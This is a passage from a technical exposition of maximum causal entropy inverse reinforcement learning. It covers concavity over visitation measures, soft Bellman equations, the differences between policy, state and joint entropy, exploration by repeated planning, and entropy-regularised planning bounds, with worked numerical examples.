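which is concavity. In the example, the two matching policies in the table have causal entropies of 0.084 and 0.168 nats, while the average of their measures has 0.763. That is almost exactly the maximum, which the fitted policy reaches with ρ(s₀,b) = 0.51 instead of 0.52.

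Equality requires ρ(s,a)/d(s) to equal ρ′(s,a)/d′(s) in every state that both agents visit, so the two policies agree there. Both agents start from the same distribution p₀, so in any first state they choose each action with the same probability. They then reach the same next states with the same probabilities, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. So ρ and ρ′ are equal, and the inequality is strict whenever they differ.

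### Why the flat directions do no harm

H is not strictly concave if we ignore the flow constraints. Ying and Zhu (2020), in *A Note on Optimization Formulations of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the entropy term for each state is homogeneous of degree one, so doubling all the entries for that state doubles the term. We can see this by writing

H(ρ) = Σₛ d(s) · H(π(·|s))

If we keep the policy fixed and change only the numbers of visits d(s), H changes along a straight line and has no curvature.

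No two feasible measures differ in this way, because the policy and the starting distribution determine how often the agent visits each state. In the example, doubling ρ(s₁,c) and ρ(s₁,d) without changing ρ(s₀,b) would mean that the agent visits s₁ twice as often as it arrives there.

The feature constraints are linear, so the feasible measures that satisfy them still form a polytope. If this polytope isn't empty, a continuous, strictly concave function has exactly one maximum on it. The optimal ρ is therefore unique, and so is the policy in every state it visits. The weight vector θ may not be unique, since several weight vectors may produce the same behaviour.

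Using ρ also reduces the number of variables. With 10 states, four actions and 20 steps, the 2010 formulation has variables for about 10³² sequences of states and actions. Using a separate measure for each step requires 800 variables, and using one discounted measure for the whole trajectory requires 40.

Other functions share this property with entropy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that any strictly convex penalty on the action probabilities in each state becomes a strictly convex penalty on ρ when averaged over visits. An earlier paper had suggested that this is not always true.

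### The value function as a multiplier

*A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) derives the soft Bellman equations directly from the problem over ρ. It uses long-run average rewards, but the discounted version follows the same steps and is slightly simpler.

For a fixed reward r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), we want the ρ with the highest total of reward and entropy. Attach a multiplier V(s) to the flow constraint of each state. After we collect the terms that contain each ρ(s,a), the Lagrangian is

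Σₛ p₀(s)V(s) + Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s,a) · [r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)V(s′) − V(s) − log(ρ(s,a)/d(s))]

The derivative of H needs some care, because ρ(s,a) also appears in d(s):

∂H/∂ρ(s,a) = −log(ρ(s,a)/d(s)) − 1 + Σ_b ρ(s,b)/d(s) = −log π(a|s)

The last sum equals 1 and cancels the −1. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero therefore gives

log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)V(s′)

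The probabilities ρ(s,a)/d(s) add up to 1 by construction, so V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)). These are the equations from the last section. The constraint ρ(s,a) ≥ 0 needs no multiplier because an exponential is always positive.

In the earlier derivation, V was an abbreviation for the terms that were the same for every action. Here, V(s) is the amount by which one more start in state s would raise the best total of reward and entropy. Each use of action b adds half an arrival at s₁ on average, which is worth half of V(s₁).

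Ying and Zhu also describe the mirror image of this problem, which has only the prices as variables. If every state has some chance of being the starting state, we can find V by minimising

Σₛ p₀(s)V(s), subject to V(s) ≥ log Σₐ exp(r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)V(s′))

Each feasible V gives an upper bound on what the agent can achieve, and the lowest bound is exact. The constraints remain convex if r = θ·φ and θ is also unknown. If we subtract θ·μ̂ from the objective and minimise over θ and V together, the entire inverse problem becomes a single convex programme with no nested planning problem.

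### The cost of a different policy

The derivation also gives the exact cost of following some other policy. Neu and colleagues proved concavity by measuring how far H lies below its tangent planes, and found that the gap is an average relative entropy. For a fixed reward, let π* be the best policy. An agent with policy π and state marginal d then falls short of the best total of reward and entropy by

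Σₛ d(s) · KL(π(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s))

The linear terms vanish here because Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s,a)·[V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)V(s′)] equals Σₛ p₀(s)V(s) for every feasible ρ. In the example at θ = 1, an agent that tosses a fair coin in each state falls short of the optimum by 0.109. Nearly all of this gap comes from s₁, where the agent picks the worthless action d half the time. At s₀ the best policy is already close to an even split.

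### What was new

In 2017, Neu and colleagues credited the link between the soft Bellman equations and entropy maximisation to Ziebart's 2010 thesis and a 2012 paper by Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar. Both treated episodes where the state includes the time step, so no state can occur twice in a trajectory. Each entry of ρ is then the probability of one particular event, and H is a sum of ordinary conditional entropies, one for each step.

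In 2017, Neu and colleagues extended the argument to environments where states recur, so the same V(s) applies at every time step. They knew of only one comparable proof of convexity, from the same year, but Ho and Ermon had published one for discounted problems in 2016.

Their main setting, the long-run average, has no starting distribution and no discounting. Visits to each state equal arrivals at it, and the entries of ρ sum to 1. The multiplier of that last constraint is the best average of reward plus entropy per step, and it is subtracted from the reward in the Bellman equation. V is then unique only up to a constant, because one of the flow constraints is redundant. Added together, they say only that total visits equal total arrivals, which is always true. With discounting, none of the constraints is redundant and V is unique.

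*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* rewrites the problem in the same way for large populations. In that setting, the state marginal d(s) must equal the observed population distribution, so it is a known constant. This removes the flat directions, because the number of visits to each state is fixed.

### Why the Lagrangian gave the right answer

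Gleave and Toyer's derivation over policies follows a standard recipe for convex optimisation. The recipe can give a wrong answer for a non-convex problem, because the minimum of the dual can lie strictly above the true maximum. That can't happen here, because for any θ the best total over policies equals the best total over measures. Both versions of the problem therefore have the same dual function, and in the convex version, over measures, the minimum of the dual equals the true maximum.

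*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) also rewrites its planning problem over ρ, in this case with an entropy bonus and limits on expected costs. It then applies Slater's condition, a standard test for convex problems that requires a point that strictly satisfies the inequality constraints.

For MCE IRL, finite weights that produce the optimal ρ exist if some matching ρ gives every reachable state-action pair a positive number of visits. This condition would fail if the demonstrator in the example had an average feature of exactly 1. The expected feature equals 1 − 2ρ(s₁,d), so the agent could match that average only by never taking d. The optimal ρ would still be unique, splitting evenly between a and b with entropy log 2, but no finite θ would produce it because every finite θ gives d a positive probability.

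### Inverse reinforcement learning as visitation matching

So far the reward has been a weighted sum of given features. Ho and Ermon asked what happens if it can be any function of the state and action. This amounts to having one feature for every state-action pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 elsewhere. The feature expectations are then the entries of ρ themselves, and the problem becomes

maximise H(ρ), subject to the flow constraints and ρ(s,a) = ρ_demo(s,a) for every pair

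The multipliers of the matching constraints are the rewards r(s,a), and the dual problem is to find the reward that minimises

max over ρ of [H(ρ) + Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a) · (ρ(s,a) − ρ_demo(s,a))]

This is MCE IRL with an unrestricted reward (Ho and Ermon use costs, which are negative rewards). Inverse reinforcement learning is therefore the dual of visitation matching. Only the demonstrator's measure satisfies the constraints. Because H is strictly concave, planning with the recovered reward and the entropy bonus has a unique solution, so it reproduces ρ_demo exactly.

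Only one visitation measure is feasible in this problem, but the result still depends on the entropy term. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that without it, the all-zero reward would again be a solution.

One reward that works is r(s,a) = log π_demo(a|s). Substituting it into the soft Bellman equations gives V = 0 in every state and returns the demonstrator's policy. We can write this reward down without any inference, so reproducing ρ exactly doesn't show that we have learned what the demonstrator wants. The reward is finite only if the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability in every state, since log 0 is minus infinity.

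### Restricting the reward

Restricting the reward relaxes the requirement that the two visitation measures match. Ho and Ermon proved more generally that any convex penalty on rewards becomes a convex penalty on the difference between the two measures. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe the same relationship for restricted sets of rewards.

| Rewards allowed | What the recovered measure has to match |
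|---|---|
| Any function of state and action | All of ρ_demo, exactly |
| Any weighted sum of the features | The feature expectations, exactly |
| Weighted sums with θ of length at most 1 | The feature expectations, with their distance traded off against entropy |
| Weighted sums whose absolute weights total at most 1 | The feature expectations, with the largest single gap traded off against entropy |

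In the example, matching the average of 0.96 requires θ = 1.23. If we allow only weights up to 1, the search stops at θ = 1, where the expected feature is 0.939. Closing the remaining gap would reduce the entropy by more than the gap multiplied by the capped weight.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that if the restricted set contains a reward that explains the demonstrator, planning with the recovered reward still reproduces ρ_demo exactly. Otherwise the fitted policy can differ greatly from the demonstrator's. For example, a demonstrator who takes action a 90% of the time and action d on 40% of visits to s₁ also has an average feature of 0.96. The policy fitted with the single feature takes a only 49% of the time, while the one fitted with an unrestricted reward takes it 90% of the time.

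### Why exact matching fails with finite data

In practice, we have to estimate ρ_demo from recorded trajectories. Ho and Ermon explain that in a large environment, most entries of this estimate are exactly zero, so exact matching prevents the policy from ever visiting those state-action pairs. For example, a hundred trips of 50 road segments each could cover at most 5,000 of the 900,000 transitions in the Pittsburgh road model. The matching policy would avoid all the others only because the recorded trips didn't include them.

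In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, complete recordings satisfy the flow constraints, so a policy can match them exactly. But the reward then adds nothing to behaviour cloning, because the matching policy takes each action in a recorded state as often as the recordings do (with later steps discounted) and has no guidance in any other state.

When transitions are random, exact matching is usually impossible. In the sample of 100 trajectories from the last section, 51 took b, and by chance 30 of those reached s₁. The estimated visits to s₁ are 0.30, but the flow constraint requires half of 0.51, or 0.255, so no policy has the estimated measure.

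The search for a reward then never ends. A reward of c for every visit to s₁ and −c/2 for every use of b averages zero under any policy, so it gives no reason to change behaviour. Yet the recorded trajectories earn 0.30c − 0.255c = 0.045c. The demonstrator seems to beat every possible policy by an amount that grows with c, so the search keeps raising c.

Ho and Ermon's remedy is to penalise the mismatch more gently, which leads to adversarial imitation. Another is to bound the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculated how many trajectories are enough if the absolute weights total at most 1 and the demonstrator is optimal, with the entropy bonus, for some reward in that set. With N trajectories, the recovered policy comes within ε of the demonstrator's total of reward and entropy (multiplied by 1−γ) with probability at least 1 − δ, if

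N ≥ (32R²/ε²) · log(2k/δ)

where k is the number of features and R is the largest absolute value of any feature. For 20 features with values up to 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 21,391 trajectories, each about 42 steps long if γ = 0.9. For 20,000 features the number only doubles, to 43,496, and the size of the state space doesn't enter at all. These numbers are sufficient but may be far larger than necessary.

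The same theorem bounds the error in the policy. The absolute differences between the recovered and true action probabilities, summed in each state and averaged over the demonstrator's visits, come to at most √(2ε/α), where α is the temperature. For ε = 0.1 and α = 1, this is 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 2. The bound for the normalised visitation measure is 1/(1−γ) times as large, because small differences in choices lead to different states later on. With γ = 0.9 it is 4.5, which is above the maximum possible error of 2, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is much smaller.

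## Policy entropy, state entropy and joint entropy compared

The causal entropy H(ρ) of the last section measures how random an agent's choices are, not how widely the agent spreads its visits over the states. Researchers use "maximum entropy" for both, although the policies that maximise them can be nearly opposite. Ziebart and colleagues look for the policy with the most random actions, while *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) uses "max-ent policy" for one that visits the states as evenly as possible.

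### How the entropies add up

In this section ρ and d stand for the normalised versions, which sum to 1. The joint entropy is the entropy of ρ over state-action pairs, and the state entropy is the entropy of d over states. Since ρ(s,a) = d(s)π(a|s), the logarithm of ρ splits into two terms, and so does the entropy:

−Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s,a) log ρ(s,a) = −Σₛ d(s) log d(s) − Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s,a) log π(a|s)

The joint entropy is the sum of the state entropy and the conditional entropy of the action given the state. This conditional entropy is 1−γ times the causal entropy.

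State entropy and action entropy can vary separately. On a circular track where each state has the actions "stay" and "move on", an agent that always moves on visits every state equally often in the long run, so its state entropy is maximal and its action entropy is zero. If each state instead had two actions that both left the agent where it was, an agent choosing between them at random would have high action entropy and zero state entropy.

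If the constraints fix d, the state entropy is constant, so maximising the joint entropy gives the same policy as maximising the conditional entropy. This happens in the large-population problem mentioned in the last section. In most other problems d is free, so the choice of entropy affects the policy.

### One decision, three answers

Suppose an agent starts in s₀ and has two actions. Action x leads to a state M with four actions. Action y leads with equal chance to one of four states, N₁ to N₄, each with a single action. The trajectory then ends, and there are no rewards and no discounting. Let p be the probability of x, and let h(p) be the entropy of the choice between x and y. If the agent picks evenly among the four actions at M, then

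causal entropy = h(p) + p log 4

entropy of the second state = h(p) + (1−p) log 4

joint entropy of the second state and action = h(p) + log 4

The maximum is at p = 4/5 for causal entropy, 1/5 for state entropy and 1/2 for joint entropy.

Under causal entropy, x has a weight of 4 against 1 for y, because x leads to another choice, which adds log 4 to the entropy. The four-way split after y comes from chance and adds nothing.

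The four actions at M don't affect state entropy. The agent visits the five possible second states equally often if it goes to M one time in five.

Joint entropy counts pairs of a state and an action. Four pairs can follow x and four can follow y, so the distribution is uniform when the agent takes each action half the time. (Trajectory entropy gives the same answer here, because the second pair reveals which action came before it. The two would differ if several routes led to the same pair.)

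| Probability of x | Causal entropy | State entropy, second step | Joint entropy, second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/5 | 1.609 | 0.778 | 1.887 |
| 1/2 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 2.079 |
| 1/5 | 0.778 | 1.609 | 1.887 |

The first two columns of entropies don't add up to the third because causal entropy also includes the choice at s₀. Including the first step in the other two wouldn't change their best values of p. Discounting affects only causal entropy, because it reduces the weight of the later choice at M. With γ = 0.9, the best p falls from 0.80 to 0.78.

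The choice of entropy can also change the sign of the inferred reward. Suppose a demonstrator takes x half the time, and the only feature counts uses of x. With causal entropy, the odds of x are 4e^θ, so the fitted weight is −1.39 and the demonstrator seems to dislike x. With state entropy, the odds are e^θ/4 and the weight is +1.39. With joint entropy, the weight is zero. The worst-case theorem for causal entropy is a reason to prefer −1.39 if the aim is to predict actions, but it doesn't show that the demonstrator dislikes x.

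### Formulas that look alike

Neu and colleagues compare the two kinds of entropy when an agent must also stay close to a reference measure ρ′, which has policy π′ and state marginal d′. The agent maximises its expected reward minus α times a penalty. The penalty is either the KL divergence of π from π′, averaged over the agent's visits, or the KL divergence of ρ from ρ′. The second equals the first plus KL(d‖d′), so it also penalises small policy changes that lead the agent to very different states.

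In both problems V(s) is again the multiplier of a flow constraint and gives Q(s,a) as in the last section. The difference A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is known as the advantage of the action. The solutions are

π(a|s) = π′(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/α) for the penalty on π

ρ(s,a) ∝ ρ′(s,a) exp(A(s,a)/α) for the penalty on ρ

If we divide the second formula by its total in each state, we again get a policy proportional to π′ exp(A/α). The problems still have different solutions, because V satisfies different equations in each.

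With the penalty on π, the action probabilities have to add up to 1 in every state. This gives a soft Bellman equation with a reference policy:

V(s) = α log Σₐ π′(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α)

With the penalty on ρ, only the total over all pairs has to be 1. Neu and colleagues show that V then minimises a single function with no constraints. They treat long-run averages, and the discounted version of their function is

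(1−γ) Σₛ p₀(s)V(s) + α log Σₛ,ₐ ρ′(s,a) exp(A(s,a)/α)

We can see the difference by summing the formula for ρ over the actions in one state and solving for V:

V(s) = α log Σₐ π′(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α) − α log(d(s)/d′(s)) − c

where c is the same for every state. The extra term lowers the value of states that the agent visits more often than the reference does. It also rules out a simple backward pass, because d(s) depends on what the agent did earlier.

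For plain entropy, we drop the reference terms. In the example, the soft Bellman equation gives M a value of log 4 and each N state a value of zero, so the odds are 4 to 1. With joint entropy and p = 1/2, the agent visits M four times as often as any one N state. The term −log d(s) then cancels the log 4, so all five values are equal and the odds are even.

The joint version is the basis of relative entropy policy search, which Peters, Mülling and Altun introduced in 2010. Their method solves the problem repeatedly, each time using the last visitation measure as the new reference. It constrains the relative entropy instead of penalising it, but Neu and colleagues note that this only changes the effective temperature. They also explain that the method is a form of mirror descent, a standard method of convex optimisation, and that it converges to the optimal policy when the transitions are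 known. The entropy term limits the size of each step but has no lasting effect on the result. In MCE IRL, by contrast, the entropy term is part of the model of the demonstrator.

### Why a fixed reward can't produce even coverage

Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that a fixed reward cannot always make an ordinary planner spread visits evenly. Every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy. In the example, a deterministic agent gets a state entropy of 0 if it always takes x and 1.386 if it always takes y, while the best attainable value is 1.609, so no fixed reward has exactly the best policies for coverage as its optimal policies.

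An obvious candidate for the reward is the derivative of the state entropy with respect to d(s), −log d(s) − 1, which is higher for rarely visited states. At the optimum, all five second states have probability 1/5 and so earn the same reward. Every policy is then optimal, so maximising this reward does not single out p = 1/5. A reward from MCE IRL does determine the policy, but only because the planner keeps the entropy bonus.

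These objectives are concave functions of ρ. Researchers call the problem of maximising them a convex decision process or concave-utility reinforcement learning. Examples include exploration, planning with limits on costs, and imitation by matching visitation measures. Planning with a causal-entropy bonus is also an example, but it is unusually easy because it can be solved with the soft Bellman equations.

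Zahavy and colleagues treat the general problem as a two-player game. In each round, one player improves the policy for the current reward, and the other sets a new reward based on the visits so far. The average of the visitation measures converges to the optimum, although the individual policies need not converge. For suitable algorithms, the error of this average after K rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K.

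Geist, Pérolat and colleagues (2021), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning*, interpret this game more concretely as a very large population of agents that all follow the same policy, where a state gives less reward the more crowded it is. They proved that a policy maximises the concave objective exactly when no agent could gain by deviating from it alone. In the example, this happens when a fifth of the population takes x, since all five states are then equally crowded.

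They also recommend state entropy over joint entropy for exploration, because the usual aim is to visit all states evenly and the actions don't matter.

### Exploration by repeated planning

Hazan and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm. It keeps a mixture of policies and estimates how often the mixture visits each state. It then sets the reward of each state to the derivative of the objective, solves an ordinary planning problem to find an optimal policy for that reward, and adds this policy to the mixture with a small weight. The method applies the Frank–Wolfe algorithm from 1956, which maximises a concave function by repeatedly maximising linear approximations to it.

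Suppose we start with a policy that always takes x, and give each new policy the same weight as each earlier one. The N states have not been visited, so the first new policy takes y, and the share of x falls to 1/2. M still gets half of the visits and each N state only an eighth, so the next policy takes y too. The share of x falls to 1/3, then 1/4, then 1/5 after four rounds. The share then moves around 1/5 in ever smaller swings. Geist and colleagues point out that this equal weighting makes the algorithm identical to fictitious play, an old method for games in which each player responds to the average of past play.

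Every policy in this mixture is deterministic, and the randomness comes entirely from drawing one of them at the start. A single stochastic policy can replace the mixture, as explained in the last section.

An unvisited state would have an infinite reward, so Hazan and colleagues add a small constant inside the logarithm. This has a price. For smooth objectives, their bound on the number of rounds does not depend on the number of states. For entropy it does, and the bound is

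(40|S| / 0.1ε²) · log(log|S| / 0.1ε)

where |S| is the number of states and ε the permitted shortfall in entropy. With 100 states and ε = 0.1, this is about 25 million planning problems. The bound is a guarantee for the worst case, and the example needed only four.

They tested the method on three simulated control tasks: a car in a valley, a pendulum and a four-legged "ant". In each, the entropy of the visited states rose over the rounds and exceeded that of an agent acting at random. As the mixture grew, the ant reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time. The demonstrations were small, and the researchers counted visits on a coarse grid. They first reduced the ant's 29 state variables to seven, so they measured its coverage of a simplified state space. The planner for the ant was soft actor-critic, an algorithm that gives a bonus for random actions. The experiment thus used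 policy entropy to solve each planning problem and state coverage to set the rewards.

Later work mostly concerns the speed of convergence. In Geist and colleagues' experiments, mirror descent converged much faster than fictitious play. *Efficient Model-Based Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning through Greedy Mirror Descent* gives a version of mirror descent with a simple formula for each update and an error of order 1/√K after K iterations. *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) runs N agents at once, each with its own policy, and proves that this improves the convergence rate of the Frank–Wolfe method by a factor of 1/N. The proof assumes that the planner and the estimates of each agent's state distribution are accurate.

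### Coverage on average and coverage in one episode

The state distribution d is an average over infinitely many trajectories. In the example, each trajectory visits s₀ and one other state, so the entropy of its own visits is log 2 under any policy. Setting p = 1/5 produces even coverage only when we pool many trajectories.

Memory does not help a policy when the objective depends only on such averages. Hazan and colleagues cite a standard result that for every history-dependent policy with state-action distribution ρ and state distribution d, the policy ρ(s,a)/d(s) has the same state distribution and depends only on the current state. But Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, argue that we often care about coverage within a single episode. They describe an agent standing between two rooms with just enough time to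 explore both. If it tosses a coin each time it is in the middle, it covers the rooms evenly on average but often explores one room twice and misses the other. Mutti and colleagues say that left twice, right twice and one of each are equally likely, but with independent fair tosses the agent misses a room in half of all episodes.

An agent that remembers where it has been visits both rooms every time. An agent with a clock can do the same, since the second choice always comes at the same step. Memory becomes essential if the first visit is random. Suppose a gust of wind blows the agent into the left or right room with equal probability, after which it returns to the middle and chooses a room itself. If we count only visits to rooms, an episode has an entropy of log 2 when the agent visits both and zero when it visits one twice. Without memory, the agent repeats the first room half the time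 however it chooses, so the expected entropy is 0.35. With memory, it is 0.69. The average distribution over the rooms is even in both cases if the agent without memory tosses a fair coin.

Mutti and colleagues proved that a deterministic policy with memory can always maximise the expected entropy of a single episode, while policies without memory generally fall short. So randomness in the policy can compensate for a lack of memory when we average over episodes, but not within one. However, finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

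*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to other objectives and to any number n of episodes. It shows that the loss from optimising the average over infinitely many episodes is at most proportional to 1/√n, so the loss can be largest for a robot that gets only one attempt. This bound assumes that the objective has a limited slope. The slope of plain entropy becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so plain entropy does not meet the assumption, but a smoothed version does.

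Expected reward and feature expectations are linear in the visits, so they have the same value whether we average before or after applying them. Feature matching is therefore unaffected by the order, but imitation that measures a KL divergence between state distributions is affected. Suppose a demonstrator always explores both rooms in the example with the wind. The agent that tosses a coin has the same ρ as the demonstrator, so it passes every test of visitation matching, although half of its episodes look nothing like the demonstrations. To capture the difference, we would have to include the relevant memory in the state.

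### Which optima are unique

Joint entropy is strictly concave in ρ, so it has a unique maximum, as causal entropy does, and this maximum determines the policy in every visited state. State entropy is strictly concave in d but not in ρ. Geist and colleagues warn that the best d is unique while the policy may not be, for instance if two actions have the same effect.

The policies can differ in behaviour as well as in their labels. On the circular track, any agent that moves on with the same positive probability in every state visits all states equally often in the long run. Probabilities of 1% and 99% therefore give the same state entropy, although a lap takes about a hundred times as long at 1%. Joint entropy is highest at 50%. Maximising state entropy alone is a poor model of a demonstrator's actions because it may not determine their probabilities. Adding even a small amount of causal entropy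 makes the policy unique.

Ignoring actions also has an advantage, because state entropy doesn't change when the same action is listed twice. If we list action y under two names in the first example, the weights for causal entropy become 4 and 2, and the optimal probability of x falls from 4/5 to 2/3. With state entropy, it remains 1/5. But state entropy depends on how we divide the world into states. If we merged N₁ to N₄ into one state, the optimal probability of x under state entropy would rise from 1/5 to 1/2.

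### Inferring a reward from someone who seeks coverage

A demonstrator may care about coverage, or some other concave function of visits, as well as reward. The usual test for a reward is whether it makes the observed behaviour exactly optimal. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, proved that this test can exclude such a demonstrator's true reward. In their example, a captain can sail to three ports worth 10, 5 and 1, past dangerous waters worth −100. The direct route to the best port is optimal for these rewards, but the captain is tired, expects to make mistakes, and chooses a more forgiving route to the port worth 5. The test therefore rejects the true rewards, however much data is collected.

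They describe the captain's route without computing it from a stated objective, but our own example confirms the point. Suppose x has a reward of 1 and y has a reward of 0, and a demonstrator maximises expected reward plus the entropy of the second state. The odds of x against y are then e/4, so the demonstrator takes x about 40% of the time. Treating these choices as exactly optimal would require x and y to have equal rewards, which rules out the true reward of 1 for x.

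Çelikok and colleagues propose rewards that depend on the visitation measure as well as on the state and action. A reward passes their test if no single agent could gain by deviating while the rest of a large population keeps to the demonstrator's measure. To check a candidate, we hold the measure fixed, solve one ordinary planning problem and compare the result with the demonstrator's return. The set of rewards that pass contains every reward that can explain the behaviour. This set is very large because a reward can now vary with the whole measure, so the researcher has to restrict rewards to some family of functions.

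Their theorem does not directly apply to MCE IRL, which already assumes a concave objective of reward plus causal entropy. MCE IRL goes wrong when the demonstrator's objective has a different concave term. Suppose a demonstrator cares only about covering the second states and so takes x one time in five. MCE IRL can match this exactly with a weight of −2.77 on x. If the environment then changes so that y always leads to N₁, only two second states remain, and the demonstrator takes x half the time. The fitted model still predicts one time in five, because it represents the demonstrator's preference for coverage as a fixed penalty on x.

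## Planning with an entropy bonus

MCE IRL has to solve a planning problem with a bonus for random actions each time it tries a new reward. Engineers also use this bonus when they already know the reward, usually to encourage exploration or stabilise learning. They can choose its weight, the temperature α, whereas MCE IRL sets α to 1. This loses no generality, because halving α has the same effect on the policy as doubling every reward.

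### The soft Bellman operator

With temperature α, the soft Bellman operator T turns a value function V into a new one:

(TV)(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The planner looks for a V that T leaves unchanged. The best policy is then π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α).

If γ is below 1, there is exactly one such V. Suppose two value functions V and W differ by at most δ in any state. Their averages over the next state also differ by at most δ, so their Q values differ by at most γδ. The log-sum-exp never falls when one of the Q values rises, and adding a constant to all of them adds the same constant to the result, so TV and TW also differ by at most γδ. T is therefore called a γ-contraction. If V and W were both solutions, the largest difference between them would be at most γ times itself, so it would have to be zero.

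The same argument gives an algorithm: start from any V and apply T repeatedly. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 22 applications reduce it at least tenfold. The argument fails without discounting, and there was no finite solution for the driver who could circle the block with little penalty.

### High and low temperatures

As α approaches zero, the log-sum-exp becomes the ordinary maximum, and the policy becomes optimal for the reward alone. As α grows, the reward has less influence on the policy. The table shows the two-state example with θ = 1, where the best possible return is 1.

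| α | Probability of b | Probability of c at s₁ | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.502 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| 1 | 0.516 | 0.881 | 0.939 |
| Approaching infinity | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.707 |

Without an entropy bonus, actions a and b are equally good, so any mixture of them is optimal as long as c follows b. As the temperature approaches zero, the entropy-regularised policy approaches the mixture with the highest causal entropy, because even a tiny bonus breaks ties.

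As the temperature α goes to infinity, the optimal policy approaches the policy with the highest causal entropy overall, which is the same one obtained earlier with θ = 0. V grows without bound, but V/α approaches that maximum entropy.

### The return lost to the bonus

An agent that maximises reward plus entropy gives up some reward. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, bound the loss in one line. Let R be the expected return and H the causal entropy, let π_α be the best policy with the bonus, and let π* be an optimal policy without it. Then

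R(π_α) + αH(π_α) ≥ R(π*) + αH(π*) ≥ R(π*)

The entropy of a choice among |A| actions is at most log|A|, so H is at most log|A|/(1−γ) and

R(π*) − R(π_α) ≤ α log|A| / (1−γ)

With four actions, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the loss is at most 1.39. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the maximum possible discounted return is 10, so the loss could be up to 14% of that maximum. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, we would need α to be about 0.007.

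In a problem with a single state, the loss at these settings can't exceed 0.60. The loss can come closer to the bound when early choices affect later ones. Suppose the agent starts at a fork where two of its four actions lead to a narrow path and the other two to an open field. On the path, one action gives a reward of 0.11 per step, and the others are penalised so heavily that the agent practically never takes them. In the field, all four actions give no reward. From the fork, the path is worth 0.99 in return and the field nothing. But choosing at random in the field adds an entropy bonus of 1.25, so the agent goes there 93% of the time and loses 0.92 of return.

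At α = 0.02, the entropy bonus in the field is only 0.25, and the agent almost never goes there. The bound is proportional to α, but the actual loss can fall much faster once the bonus is too small to outweigh the differences in reward.

### Other regularisers

The uniqueness proof used only two properties of the log-sum-exp: it never falls when a Q value rises, and it shifts by the same constant as its inputs. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the same theory works for any strongly convex penalty Ω on the action probabilities in a state. The log-sum-exp is replaced by the Legendre–Fenchel transform of Ω:

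Ω*(Q) = max over p of [Σₐ p(a)Q(a) − Ω(p)]

The policy is the distribution that attains the maximum, and its probability for each action a is the derivative of Ω* with respect to Q(a). If Ω(p) = −αH(p), then Ω*(Q) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(a)/α), by the log-sum-exp identity from the background section.

Geist and colleagues showed that the resulting operator is again a γ-contraction and that the best policy is unique. If Ω always lies between L and U, the loss of return is at most (U−L)/(1−γ). For the entropy bonus, L is −α log|A| and U is 0, which gives the earlier bound of α log|A|/(1−γ).

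An alternative to the ordinary entropy bonus is the penalty ½(Σₐ p(a)² − 1), which comes from Tsallis entropy, another measure of randomness. For Q values of 1, 0.5 and −1, this penalty gives action probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, while the ordinary entropy bonus at α = 1 gives 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. With this penalty, unlike in MCE IRL, finite rewards can explain a demonstrator who never takes some action.

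The entropy bonus can be replaced with a penalty of α times the KL divergence from a reference policy π′, which leads to the soft Bellman equation with a reference policy from the last section. A uniform π′ gives the same policy as the entropy bonus but lowers every V by α log|A|/(1−γ). Other reference policies can correct for how the actions are labelled. For example, if the map lists two lanes of one road separately, V doesn't change as long as π′ splits the road's probability between them. But an unsuitable reference policy can lose a lot of return. The bound on lost return becomes α log(1/p)/(1−γ), where p is the smallest probability in π′. If the least likely action has a probability of 1%, the bound at our settings rises from 1.39 to 4.6.

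The exact formula for the shortfall from following the wrong policy also generalises. For the entropy bonus, the shortfall in reward plus entropy was α times a KL divergence averaged over the agent's visits. O'Donoghue (2022), in *On the connection between Bregman divergence and value*, replaces α times the KL divergence with the Bregman divergence of Ω, which measures how far Ω at the agent's policy lies above the plane tangent to Ω at the best policy. The formula is exact if the best policy gives every action a positive probability. Otherwise it gives only a lower bound on the shortfall. In the three-action example, an agent that always takes the worst action falls short by 2.06, but the divergence is only 0.81, because it leaves out how much worse the action is than it needed to be for the best policy to exclude it.

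Regularisation alone doesn't make planning with errors more accurate. Geist and colleagues allowed for errors in each step of the computation and obtained the same error bound as for ordinary planning. They point out that their theory therefore justifies using a regulariser but doesn't explain why regularised algorithms do well in practice.

### Planning as inference

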